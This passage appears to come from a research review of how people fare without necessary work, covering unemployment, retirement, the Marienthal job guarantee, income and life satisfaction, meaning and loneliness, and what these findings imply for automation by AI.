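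Creed and Macintyre tested the two theories against each other by surveying unemployed Australians. Chan and colleagues report that financial strain was the strongest predictor of well-being, as Fryer would expect. But people who felt they lacked status, a structured day or a shared purpose also fared worse, and financial strain did not explain this. Contact with others and regular activity made no clear difference. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so cause and effect may partly run the other way, since depressed people may find it harder to structure their days.

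In several European surveys, unemployed people saw their friends and family at least as often as employed people did. But they gave up clubs and expensive outings, mainly because they were short of money. They also tended to mix with other unemployed people, perhaps to avoid feeling ashamed.

Other comparisons support Fryer. Plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger welfare states. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe. Americans and Europeans also differ in how they think about work, so comparisons between American states are more convincing. Job loss raised the risk of suicide less in states with more generous unemployment benefits. Money therefore prevents some of the harm, though Chan and colleagues conclude that lost income does not account for all of it.

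### Deaths after plant closures

Ill people are more likely to lose their jobs, so a high death rate among the unemployed does not prove that unemployment is dangerous. But when a whole plant closes, healthy and ill workers lose their jobs together. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) used Danish registers to follow 33,070 men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. All of them had worked full time and had been steadily employed for years. The study compared them with men at firms that were not shrinking, giving more weight to those who most resembled the men who lost their jobs.

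The men who lost their jobs were 79 per cent more likely to die in the year of the closure, and 11 per cent more likely to die over the long run. Chan and colleagues take these figures from the published version of the study and describe the second as the effect twenty years later. In the working paper, the figures are 84 and 10 per cent, and the second covers all twenty years together, so it does not show that the men were still dying at a higher rate in the twentieth year. But if the closures had only brought forward the deaths of men who were about to die anyway, the total deaths in the two groups should have nearly evened out over twenty years, and they did not.

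The extra deaths came from circulatory disease, suicide, traffic accidents and alcohol, among other causes. Deaths from cancer did not rise, which supports the method. Job loss should not cause much cancer within a few years, but if the men who lost their jobs had been less healthy from the start, they would probably have had more of it. In Sweden, *Alcohol-related morbidity and mortality following involuntary job loss* (2015) covered women as well as men and reported more alcohol-related deaths and hospital stays among both.

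Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, studied Pennsylvanian men who lost long-held jobs. Their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after the loss and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. If an increase of that latter size lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 12 to 18 months earlier.

These percentages sound more alarming than they should, because few men of working age die in any given year. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, a Dutch study of older men, found that the closure of a firm raised the chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points, or six extra deaths for every thousand men who lost their jobs. Plant closures are common, so this still adds up to a great many deaths.

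All these studies measure the effect of losing a job, not of living without one. The figures include men who soon found other work, sometimes for much lower pay, and come from societies where nearly all other men of that age had jobs. They are therefore a better guide to what might happen while machines are replacing workers than to life in a society that has got used to the change.

### Daily mood and life satisfaction

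Unemployment lowers life satisfaction and damages mental health, and both effects tend to get worse the longer it lasts. Some people remain less satisfied for years after they find another job. Yet some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good from hour to hour as people with jobs. Chan and colleagues attribute this to how the two groups spend their time, since many people do not enjoy their work much and someone without a job can spend those hours on something more pleasant.

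Suppose a man with a job is awake for sixteen hours a day. He rates his eight hours of work at 4 out of 10 and his eight hours of free time at 7, so his average mood is 5.5. After he loses the job, he worries about it and rates his free time at only 6. He now has thirteen hours of it, and spends the other three on job applications, which he rates at 3. His average mood barely falls, to 5.4, because no longer spending eight hours at work almost makes up for the unpleasant applications and the less enjoyable free time.

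If a survey asks an unemployed man how satisfied he is with his life as a whole, he probably compares it with the life he expected to have, or with his neighbours' lives, rather than averaging how he felt each hour. By that standard his life is going badly, so he can truthfully say he is disappointed with it even if he had a fairly good day.

For the fourth premise, this means that people in a society without jobs need not feel gloomy from day to day. Someone who thinks that only pleasant experience matters could take the finding as good news. But people also care whether their lives are going well by their own standards, and pleasant days do not guarantee that. Those standards can change, however, and retirement shows how much people's judgments of their lives depend on them.

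### What happens when people retire

Chan and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, although most have less money than before and many are in worse health. One study followed people through retirement and found three patterns. About 70 per cent hardly changed, and another 25 per cent became less satisfied at first but later recovered. The remaining 5 per cent or so, many of whom had left stressful or unhappy situations, grew steadily more satisfied. The study found no group whose well-being fell permanently. But it included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so it missed some of those who may have fared worst.

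These averages include the 20 to 30 per cent of retirees who say they had to stop working because of illness, redundancy or the need to care for someone. Their physical and mental well-being is lower than that of people who chose to retire, even when researchers adjust for differences in health and income. Such adjustments are never perfect, because two people with the same diagnosis may be ill to different degrees. Still, the gap appears in several countries, and people who retire to spend time with their families or on their own interests do not show the same decline in mental health as those forced out by their employers or by illness.

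Retiring slightly reduces people's sense of purpose on average, but people whose jobs were physically hard or gave them little say over their work often feel more purpose after they retire. What a person loses by leaving work therefore depends partly on how much the job gave them.

Retirement can also have a cost that people may not notice when they rate their lives. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries whose pension rules lead people to stop work at different ages, and found that retiring early reduces cognitive ability. People with failing memories may retire sooner, but the comparison avoids this problem because pension rules affect when people retire and have no obvious direct effect on memory. Later research in the United States and Britain confirmed the finding. The usual explanation is that people lose mental skills they stop using. If so, people in a society without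 work could be content while losing abilities they would have kept by doing something difficult.

People can also keep them without paid work. Older people who volunteer have better memories, better health and more sense of purpose than those who don't, and the benefits appear at about one hour a week. Healthy people find it easier to volunteer, which may explain part of the difference. Older people who occasionally look after their grandchildren also tend to have better mental health, but being the main carer causes stress, more so for grandfathers than for grandmothers.

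### Choice and the norm that people should work

Retired people differ from the unemployed in several ways: most chose to stop working, they have a reliable pension, and nobody expects them to look for a job. Researchers can separate the effects of some of these differences by studying people who move straight from unemployment into retirement.

In a German study described by Chan and colleagues, unemployed people became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they reached pension age, although their incomes and daily routines hardly changed. A wider European study found 23 per cent less depression once people passed the early retirement age in their country, even though they did not receive significantly more money from the state or take part in more social activities.

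Jahoda's theory cannot easily explain this improvement by a structured day, company or regular activity, since these people had no more of them than before. Fryer's theory cannot explain it by a higher income. They had not really chosen their situation either, because most had lost a job they wanted and never found another. But they could now call themselves retired, and they were no longer subject to the norm in most countries that adults of working age should have a job. Status is one of Jahoda's latent benefits, so the finding supports that part of her theory but casts doubt on the rest as an explanation for this particular improvement.

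The norm may not explain all of the difference. A pension is usually secure for life, whereas unemployment benefits can run out or depend on applying for jobs. An unemployed person who reaches pension age therefore gains a secure income and stops facing job rejections, as well as being called retired, which is more respectable. Fryer would emphasize the security, because people who know what they will live on can make plans even if they are no richer.

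The comparison between willing and unwilling retirees is better evidence about choice, because both groups can call themselves retired. Similarly, in a study of mothers, well-being depended more on whether they had the arrangement they wanted than on whether they had a job. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted to work had the lowest well-being, lower even than those who wanted to stay at home but worked because they needed the money.

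Other research confirms that the norm matters. A review of 29 studies found that unemployment does more harm to well-being in countries where people feel more strongly that everyone should work. In Britain, unemployment hurts people less if their partner is also unemployed, or if many people of the same sex in their region are. This is encouraging for a future in which hardly anyone has a job, because people without one would have no reason to feel like failures.

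Yet nearly everyone in Marienthal was out of work, and most were still resigned. They were also poor, and people outside the village still expected to work, so they are not a fair test. But the Danish study also gives some reason for caution, because Browning and Heinesen found that losing a job increased deaths more where local unemployment was high. Being out of work alongside many others may spare people some shame without making it easier to find another job or pay the bills.

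### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Ninety years after the first study, the public employment service ran the opposite experiment in Marienthal, offering a job to everyone in the municipality who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The programme ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Participants first had about eight weeks of training. Some then got a subsidised job with an ordinary employer, but most joined a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, looked after public gardens or helped elderly residents. Participants could turn a job down and keep their full unemployment benefits (INET Oxford, 2023), but nobody who received an offer turned it down.

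Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, put the first 62 participants in pairs of similar age, education and work history, and chose at random which member of each pair would start work four months earlier. In February 2021 they compared people who had started work with people who were still waiting. On a scale from 0 to 1, well-being was 0.73 among those working and 0.58 among those waiting. Those working also scored higher on a combined measure of pay and Jahoda's latent benefits, at 0.68 against 0.57. Depression and anxiety did not clearly change.

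Only about twenty people in each group answered these questions, and their incomes also rose, from an average of €888 to €1,280 a month. The trial therefore shows that a decent job at a decent wage helps the long-term unemployed, but not how much of the benefit comes from the work itself.

Of the parts of the combined measure, financial strain improved most, followed by the feeling that others recognised one's worth. How structured people's days felt improved only a quarter as much as financial strain, and that improvement could be due to chance. This fits the evidence from retirement, in which money and status seem to matter more than a timetable. But with so few people, the true effect on structure could easily be three times the estimate.

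People who had only just started training and were still waiting for their jobs also reported higher well-being than similar unemployed people in nearby towns. If this is right, the prospect of a job helped before the job could provide any company or routine, as Fryer's emphasis on planning for the future would suggest. However, only about a third of those in the other towns answered the survey, so this comparison is less reliable than the one within Marienthal.

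Long-term unemployment in the municipality almost disappeared, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the scheme pushed other people out of work. INET Oxford put the forecast cost at €29,841 per person per year, about the same as a year of unemployment benefits. Most of that money would have gone to the same people anyway, so the scheme mainly changed what they did all day and how their neighbours saw them.

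### What this implies for automation

Chan and colleagues bring together research on people who live without ordinary jobs and ask what it implies for a future with advanced AI. They conclude that how people fare without work depends mainly on three things. The first is whether they chose not to work and keep control over their lives afterwards. The second is whether they can get the latent benefits of work elsewhere, for example by volunteering. The third is their society, including how strongly it expects people to work and how well it protects those who don't.

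The evidence on choice is a problem for the utopian case, because a universal income gives people more choice only as long as there are jobs to turn down. If machines do everything, people who want to stop working can do so, but those who want a job have lost it for good. Their position would be much like that of the mothers who stayed at home against their wishes. Jacobs's survey suggests that many people could be affected, since one worker in five would not give up their job even for more than their full pay.

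The evidence on norms suggests that partial automation could be worse for well-being than full automation. If machines took a third of jobs, the remaining workers would still think it normal for an adult to have a job, so people without one would suffer much as the unemployed do now. Those who kept their jobs might suffer too, because high unemployment around them can make workers feel insecure and stay in jobs they would otherwise leave.

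Chan and colleagues go further and say that a universal basic income would be "highly insufficient" by itself. Their evidence supports this for people who lose their jobs in a society that still expects everyone to work, but much less well for a society that no longer does. Their review leaves out basic income trials because most participants still had jobs. They also say that they chose the studies by their own judgement rather than a fixed procedure, and that nearly all the research comes from industrial societies with a strong work ethic. They did not cover people who save enough to retire in their thirties or forties, who might be the closest existing example of healthy adults with a secure income and no need to work.

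The three factors are also hard to tell apart. A typical retiree has chosen to stop working, has a pension and has other people's approval, while a typical unemployed person lacks all three. Studies that vary one factor at a time, as the German one nearly does, are rare. So it is not possible to say how well people would do with a secure income and no stigma, but no choice about whether to work. Full automation would bring that combination if the machines' owners shared generously.

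How much people lose will also depend on which jobs machines take over. Many people expect automation to remove mainly dull and dangerous work, and older estimates supported this. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared two sets of estimates for the same 417 American occupations. They rated each occupation by the share of its workers who were satisfied with the job and thought it made the world a better place. In the estimates from 2013, the jobs that computers were most likely to take over had clearly lower ratings. A job with no risk of automation would score about 70 per cent on average, and a job certain to be automated would score about 53 per cent.

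The pattern disappears with estimates from 2023, which measure how many of a job's tasks language models could speed up. The most exposed jobs now score slightly higher than the least exposed, at about 64 per cent against 60, but exposure accounts for only about 1 per cent of the differences between jobs. The best jobs are therefore now about as exposed to AI as the rest. Exposed workers include teachers, therapists and senior executives.

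The two sets of estimates measure different things, and the job ratings date from 2013 to 2015. The 2023 researchers counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes, so workers who do exposed tasks will not necessarily be replaced. A teacher who marks essays in half the time may enjoy the job more, because there is more time for the pupils. If the school then decides it needs only half as many teachers, those who stay may still have a better job, but the others will have lost work they would have chosen to keep.

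## Whether people in richer countries are happier and find life more meaningful

Keynes's forecast that living standards would rise four- to eightfold has largely come true in rich countries, although most adults there still work for a living. If abundance improves well-being, people in these countries should already have greater well-being than people in poor countries and than their own grandparents had. Whether they do depends on which part of well-being researchers measure.

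### What the surveys ask

Researchers measure life satisfaction by asking people to rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. The Gallup World Poll, which interviews about 1,000 people a year in each country, asks them to imagine a ladder with their best possible life at the top and their worst at the bottom, and to say which step they are on. To measure daily mood, Gallup asks whether people laughed, enjoyed themselves, worried or felt sad or angry during much of the previous day. Other researchers message people several times a day to ask how they feel at that moment. To measure meaning, researchers ask people whether they think what they do is worthwhile, or whether they understand their purpose in life.

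One person can give very different answers to these questions. A nurse in an underfunded hospital may put herself on step 4 because she can easily picture a better life, and she may have spent yesterday worrying about a patient. She may still be sure her work is worthwhile. A country with many people in her position will score low on satisfaction and high on meaning.

The table compares two surveys. The ladder ratings come from *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the latest World Happiness Report, which ranks 147 countries. The purpose scores come from the Global Flourishing Study, which surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, mostly in 2023. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they understood their purpose in life. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave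 1* lists this question.

| Country | Ladder rating, 2023–25 | Purpose in life, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7.26 | 6.65 |
| Israel | 7.19 | 8.44 |
| Mexico | 6.97 | 8.44 |
| United States | 6.82 | 6.99 |
| Japan | 6.13 | 5.67 |
| Indonesia | 5.62 | 8.87 |
| Kenya | 4.67 | 8.51 |
| India | 4.54 | 8.04 |

Sweden ranks fifth in the world on the ladder but twentieth of 22 countries for purpose, while Kenya ranks 110th on the ladder and second for purpose.

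Even two questions about satisfaction can give different results. The Global Flourishing Study asked people both the ladder question and a plain question about how satisfied they were with life. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, found that in all 22 countries answers to the plain question were more closely related to the rest of people's well-being, including their health, relationships and sense of meaning. They think the ladder may lead people to focus on money and status. If the World Happiness Report used the plain question instead, they expect Sweden would attract less attention and Indonesia more. However, their evidence about money is mixed, because in 14 of the 22 countries answers to the plain question were also more closely related to financial worries.

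### Satisfaction and the logarithm of income

Finland has the highest ladder rating, at 7.76, and Afghanistan the lowest, at 1.45. The countries near the top are mostly rich, though Costa Rica is fourth with only about a third of American output per head, while the United States is 23rd. Economists usually describe the overall pattern with the formula

satisfaction = a + b ln(income)

where a sets the general level and b measures how strongly satisfaction rises with income. In 2008 the economist Angus Deaton estimated from the Gallup World Poll that b was about 0.84 across countries.

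Suppose b is 0.8 and people in a country with an average income of $10,000 rate their lives at 5. Doubling their income adds 0.8 × ln 2, or about 0.55 points, to their rating, whatever income they start with. They would rate their lives at 5.55 with $20,000, 6.11 with $40,000 and 6.66 with $80,000.

An eightfold rise in income, the top of Keynes's range, is three doublings and so would add about 1.7 points. That is a large gain, roughly the difference between Indonesia and Sweden. But by the same formula, a country with an average rating of 7 would reach a perfect 10 once its income had grown about 42-fold. The formula must fail before incomes get that high, so it is a poor guide to the unlimited wealth that Musk describes.

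Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective well-being and income*, found that richer people are more satisfied even after their basic needs are met. Among the incomes people have today, they found no level above which this stopped being true, whether they compared countries or individuals, and under several definitions of "basic needs". This does not prove that money makes people more satisfied, since rich countries also tend to have healthier people, more honest governments and more people with a friend to call on.

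Helliwell and colleagues try to separate these influences by comparing countries with similar health, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption. Among such countries, people in one with twice the output per head rate their lives only about 0.2 points higher on the ladder. By the same estimates, people in a country where 95 per cent have someone to count on in trouble would rate their lives about 0.4 points higher than people in one where 80 per cent do. Some of these advantages cost money, so 0.2 may understate the effect of income. But output per head did not predict how often people laughed or enjoyed themselves, while having someone to count on did.

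People can also be satisfied with very little money. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Eric Galbraith and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,966 people in small Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites around the world. Most of the communities had less than $1,000 a year per person in cash, yet average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. With b at 0.8, a community living on $1,000 per person should rate itself about 3.5 points below one living on $80,000, but the average in these communities was about the same as Americans' average on the ladder.

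Cash income understates what these people have, because many of them grow, catch or gather much of their food. The researchers also used the plain satisfaction question, and they did not choose the sites at random. Even so, the results show that people can be satisfied with their lives without a rich country's income. This is not evidence that people can do without necessary striving, since farmers and fishers who stopped working would soon run out of food.

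### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer countries tend to be happier than poorer ones at any one time, but countries do not seem to become happier as they grow richer. By happiness he meant how people evaluate their lives, not their mood. Moses Abramovitz named this the Easterlin paradox in 1979, according to *Richard A. Easterlin*, O'Connor's (2026) memoir of him.

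Easterlin's main explanation was that people judge their income against other people's. Someone who gets a pay rise while colleagues do not is more satisfied, but a rise for everyone puts nobody ahead. People also get used to what they have. If this explanation is complete, abundance for everyone would do little to make anyone more satisfied.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, replied with data from many more countries. They found that satisfaction rises with income between countries about as steeply as it does between people in the same country. This is hard to explain if people's satisfaction depends only on how their income compares with their neighbours', because Swedes would then have no more reason to be satisfied than Kenyans. Stevenson and Wolfers concluded that income itself matters and that satisfaction rises with economic growth.

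Easterlin's supporters have another explanation for why people in rich countries are more satisfied. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) argues that the countries which industrialised first also had strong institutions and good schools, and were the first to adopt unemployment insurance, worker protection and other policies that make people more satisfied. On this view, these policies would have made their people happier even if the countries had grown more slowly. But such policies cost money, so growth may still have helped indirectly.

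The two sides also disagree about how to test the paradox over time. Satisfaction falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so data from a few years can make growth look more important than it is. O'Connor therefore compares trends over at least ten years, and preferably longer, and asks whether satisfaction rose more in the countries that grew faster. In data covering up to 123 countries, he and Easterlin found no reliable relationship. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, reached the opposite conclusion from 118 survey series, each at least twenty years long, in 48 countries.

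O'Connor adds that even by the largest estimate he and Easterlin obtained, a country that grew one percentage point faster every year would need about a century to raise average satisfaction by one point. After a century of such growth, income would be 2.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been, and the formula with b at 0.8 predicts a gain of 0.8 points. The largest estimate is therefore at least as strong as the relationship between rich and poor countries, and the logarithm in the formula already implies that growth raises satisfaction slowly.

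The dispute is also hard to settle because any effect would be slow. If Stevenson and Wolfers are right, an extra percentage point of annual growth should raise satisfaction by only 0.16 points over twenty years, which a war or a change in the order of the survey questions could easily hide. Researchers would expect to find no reliable effect if growth did nothing, but they would also be quite likely to find none if Stevenson and Wolfers are right.

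Poor countries that have grown quickly are a better test because the predicted gains are larger. O'Connor reports that Nigeria's output per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, which should have raised average satisfaction by about 1.3 points, but satisfaction fell. It hardly changed in India despite rapid growth, and in China it fell before it recovered. Growth may still have helped people in these countries while something else made them less satisfied. In China, unemployment rose and the state withdrew much of the security that workers used to have.

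Growth can also cause some of the damage. If traffic makes a street too dangerous for children to play in, parents may pay for a sports club and drive them there. The economy grows, and the parents work longer to buy something their children used to have for free. Some economists call this defensive growth. Growth of this kind gives little reason to expect that people will stop striving as they get richer.

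O'Connor cites research in which life satisfaction more often rose with economic growth when inequality did not increase and people continued to trust one another. Easterlin thought full employment and a social safety net did more for satisfaction than growth did. An automated economy could afford a very generous safety net, but its machines might end full employment.

### Recent trends, especially among the young

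The paradox is compatible with changes in national satisfaction. Helliwell and colleagues found that satisfaction rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries between 2006–10 and 2023–25, and fell significantly in 41. Most of the countries that gained a full point or more are in Central and Eastern Europe. Among the Western industrial countries, satisfaction fell significantly in 15 and rose significantly in only 4.

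Some of the largest falls were among young people. In 85 of the 136 countries, people under 25 rate their lives higher than people of that age did in 2006–10. But in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, their ratings fell by an average of 0.86 points. With b at 0.8, a fall that size would be expected if these countries had lost about two-thirds of their income, but they grew richer. The share of young people there who had felt sad for much of the previous day rose from 15 to 25 per cent.

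Social media may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. Young Latin Americans became more satisfied over the same period, although 90 per cent of them use social media, compared with 96 per cent in the four English-speaking countries. Helliwell and colleagues think that much depends on how young people use it and on the society around them. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, the gain in satisfaction associated with a strong sense of belonging at school was four times as large as the gain associated with light rather than heavy social media use. Some of the gain associated with belonging may arise because satisfied girls find it easier to feel that they belong.

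These figures show that a new generation in a very rich society can be no more satisfied than earlier ones, even with more goods and entertainment. But young people in most other countries did better as those countries grew richer, so the figures do not show that wealth harms the young.

### Whether more money stops improving mood

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' mood on the previous day improved with income up to about $75,000 and then stayed the same. That finding is widely known, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that average mood kept improving with income well beyond $200,000. He had asked 33,391 employed Americans, usually three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt on a scale from very bad to very good.

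Kahneman and Killingsworth then investigated why their results differed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reports a plateau in Killingsworth's data, but only among the unhappiest 15 to 20 per cent of people at each income. Their mood improved quickly with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all above it. The mood of people in the middle kept improving steadily, and that of the happiest improved faster above $100,000 than below. The researchers suggest that once a person has enough money, more of it cannot do much about grief, heartbreak or depression.

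The earlier study missed gains among happier people because it used yes-or-no questions. Most Americans with good incomes say they enjoyed themselves yesterday and did not feel sad, so their answers don't show whether they were fairly cheerful or delighted.

The plateau among the unhappy may not exist either. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three authors assumed a threshold of $100,000 based on the earlier study and did not estimate it from the new data. When he estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, he found no strong evidence that the unhappiest people's mood stopped improving above that income. If it levelled off at all, it was above $200,000, where there were few people to study.

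The relationship between income and happiness is weak, whatever its exact shape. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 was about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000. At that rate, an eightfold rise in income would add fewer than four points. Killingsworth and colleagues note that in the 2010 study, a fourfold difference in income mattered to mood about as much as whether it was a weekend.

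That comparison suggests that free time might improve people's mood more than the goods that machines could provide. But people may enjoy weekends partly for the company. Everyone in Killingsworth's study also had a job, so it cannot show how people with high incomes feel without jobs.

### Why poorer countries report more meaning

In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014), Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener compared 132 countries using the Gallup World Poll. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to feel that their lives had meaning, partly because they were more religious. Religion still explained part of the gap after Oishi and Diener accounted for education, birth rates and individualism.

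In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) have since found the same pattern with different questions. They call the negative relationship between output per head and meaning "particularly striking", but say they are not claiming that higher output lowers meaning. They suspect that much of the difference reflects the decline of religion in rich countries.

Lower average meaning in richer countries does not show that individuals lose meaning as they get richer. Suppose people in the richer half of a poor country rate their sense of purpose at 8.6 on average and those in the poorer half at 8.2, while in a rich country the two halves average 7.2 and 6.8. People in the rich country report less purpose overall, but within each country richer people report more. Similarly, *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of earlier studies, reports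 that people who find their lives meaningful are usually also more satisfied, although countries where people report more meaning tend to have lower average satisfaction.

Part of the gap between countries may come from the way people answer surveys. Agreeing strongly that "I understand my purpose in life" may seem natural in one language and boastful in another, and people tend to describe themselves more favourably to an interviewer than on a web form. For reasons like these, VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating their country averages as rankings. But they doubt that answering habits explain the whole gap, because Japan, for example, also scores low on yes-or-no questions, which have no middle option.

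But the results depend a good deal on which questions a survey asks. In the Global Flourishing Study, Indonesians score almost two points higher than Americans for purpose. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* measured purpose with different questions from 2009 to 2019, and reports a score of 0.79 for both countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

Age does not explain the gap in purpose between rich and poor countries. Rich countries have older populations, but older people report more purpose, with an average of 7.88 at age 80 and over compared with 7.33 at ages 18 to 24. If all countries had the same mix of ages, the gap would probably be slightly larger.

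Religion explains more. Across the 22 countries, *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1* gives an average purpose score of 8.49 for people who attend religious services more than once a week and 7.19 for people who never attend. Indonesia and Sweden are 2.2 points apart, so even if every Indonesian attended more than once a week and no Swede ever did, this 1.3-point difference would account for only about three-fifths of the gap. But religion may also give meaning to people who seldom attend, for example through festivals and customs they share with their neighbours.

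Family size may matter too. ScienceAlert, in an article on the Global Flourishing Study, notes that people in countries with higher birth rates often report more meaning in life. Married people also report more purpose than single people (7.89 against 7.27). People with large families have someone who clearly depends on them for many years. However, Oishi and Diener's results suggest that religion matters even among countries with similar birth rates.

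Even if differences in religion and family size explain the gap, wealth could still cause it indirectly. People may become less religious and have fewer children because they are richer and more secure, and find less meaning in life as a result. Oishi and Diener's results are consistent with this, but a comparison made at one time cannot establish it. In the countries that grew rich, religion might have declined for other reasons, such as education or the spread of science. To find out, researchers would need to follow countries for decades as they grow richer. Researchers on the Global Flourishing Study plan to interview the same people every year for five years, which is probably too short a time for a country's wealth or religion to change much.

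Israel shows that people in a rich country can still report a strong sense of meaning. It ranks eighth in the world on the ladder and scores 8.44 for purpose, as high as Mexico. Israelis are also more religious than people in most rich countries and have much larger families. Israel therefore fits the explanation based on religion and family size better than the idea that wealth destroys meaning directly. Its example is less reassuring for people who are not religious and do not want several children.

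The comparison between countries is also weak evidence about the end of necessary work, because no rich country has reached it. Most working-age Swedes have a job, even if a Swede who loses one faces much less hardship than a Kenyan does. Across all countries in the Global Flourishing Study, people looking for work score 7.08 for purpose, compared with 7.67 for employees and 7.80 for retired people. So if Swedes do find less meaning in life than Kenyans, they do so while nearly all of them still have to earn a living, and keeping everyone in work would not be enough to close the gap.

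## Whether rich societies are lonelier

Many people believe that wealth isolates people. A family with its own car, washing machine and television has less reason to borrow from the neighbours or go out with them, so a society where everyone is very rich might be very lonely. That would offset some of the benefits of abundance, since lonely people tend to be less satisfied with their lives. The belief combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. One is that people in rich countries are lonelier than people in poor ones, and the other is that people have become lonelier as their countries grew richer.

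### Loneliness and being alone

Loneliness is the distress of having less company, or less satisfying company, than one wants. Researchers have to ask people whether they feel lonely, because only they know. Gallup asks people whether they felt lonely during much of the previous day, and the European Social Survey asks how much of the past week they felt lonely. Psychologists often use the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire that usually has twenty items about how often people lack company or feel left out.

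People often confuse loneliness with living alone, spending time alone or having nobody to rely on. Statistics offices count one-person households. Time-use surveys ask who was in the room during each activity of the previous day, so an hour on the phone to a friend counts as an hour alone. Gallup asks people whether they have relatives or friends they can count on when they are in trouble. A widow who lives alone and sees her sister twice a week may have all the company she wants, while a new mother who is never by herself may badly miss her friends.

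Meeting friends often is only weakly related to loneliness. *An overview of what social connections are, why they matter*, a chapter of a report by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, examines this relationship in 23 European countries in 2022. The correlation between meeting friends every day and feeling lonely most or all of the time was −0.02, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. That figure understates the relationship, because the correlation between two uncommon conditions cannot fall far below zero. About 12 per cent of people met friends daily and 6 per cent were often lonely. With those shares, a correlation of −0.02 means that about 5 per cent of people who met friends daily were often lonely, compared with about 6 per cent of everyone else.

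### Rich and poor countries

According to the World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), about one person in six is lonely, with rates of about 24 per cent in low-income countries and 11 per cent in high-income countries. WHO also links loneliness to 871,000 deaths a year, but lonely people are often poor or ill as well, so it is hard to know how many of those deaths loneliness caused.

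Loneliness is more common in low-income countries, according to WHO figures reported in *Loneliness, Social Isolation Linked to 871,000 Annual Deaths, WHO Finds* (Anderson, 2025), which quotes a researcher who had not expected this. Some of the figures are uncertain because WHO used a statistical model to estimate loneliness in countries that do not measure it. But *Loneliness around the world* (Leblang and Wesselbaum, 2026) found the same pattern in Gallup's interviews with 218,048 people in 148 countries. The share who had felt lonely for much of the previous day was 31.3 per cent in low-income countries, 23.1 per cent in middle-income countries and 15.7 per cent in high-income ones.

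Gallup's *Over 1 in 5 People Worldwide Feel Lonely a Lot* warns that some people, especially in Africa, may answer yes to the loneliness question only because they spent part of the day physically alone. That would exaggerate loneliness in poor countries. But poorer people also report more loneliness than richer people in the same country, and differences in translation are less likely to explain that gap. In *Loneliness, depression, and generalized anxiety across eight countries*, 48.1 per cent of people in the poorest fifth said they were lonely, compared with 34.0 per cent in the richest fifth.

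Differences within countries could still reflect relative rather than absolute poverty, since a man who cannot afford the bar his friends go to may lose touch with them however rich the country is. But some obstacles to seeing friends seem to shrink as people get richer. WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) suggests that poverty leaves people with less time and fewer places to meet. Across 22 European countries, the share of people who could not afford to share a drink or meal with friends or family once a month fell from 9 per cent in 2009, during the financial crisis, to 5 per cent in 2022.

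Income is not the only influence. In Gallup's 2023 figures, loneliness ranged from 6 per cent in Vietnam to 45 per cent in Comoros, neither of which is rich. In the eight-country survey, Indians reported much less loneliness than Brazilians, who are considerably richer. Still, both international comparisons contradict the claim that people in rich countries are lonelier. But Leblang and Wesselbaum found that the link between loneliness and low life satisfaction is strongest in rich countries, so the smaller number of lonely people there may be especially unhappy with their lives.

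### Whether loneliness has risen

Loneliness could be lower in rich countries than in poor ones and still be higher there than it was fifty years ago. The best evidence of a rise concerns teenagers and young adults, and most of it is recent. *Trends in loneliness in 17 European countries between 2006 and 2015* (Amendola and von Wyl, 2024) reviews earlier research in which American school and college students became slightly less lonely between 1978 and 2012. In 37 countries, loneliness at school stayed level from 2000 to 2012 and then rose until 2018.

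The OECD's *Trends in social connections* reports a further rise in loneliness among young Europeans. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who felt lonely most or all of the time rose from 3.3 to 4.3 per cent, and the share who never felt lonely fell by 14 percentage points. The pandemic may explain much of this change. Young Norwegians became lonelier in 2020 and 2021, but by 2025 they had improved more than any other age group.

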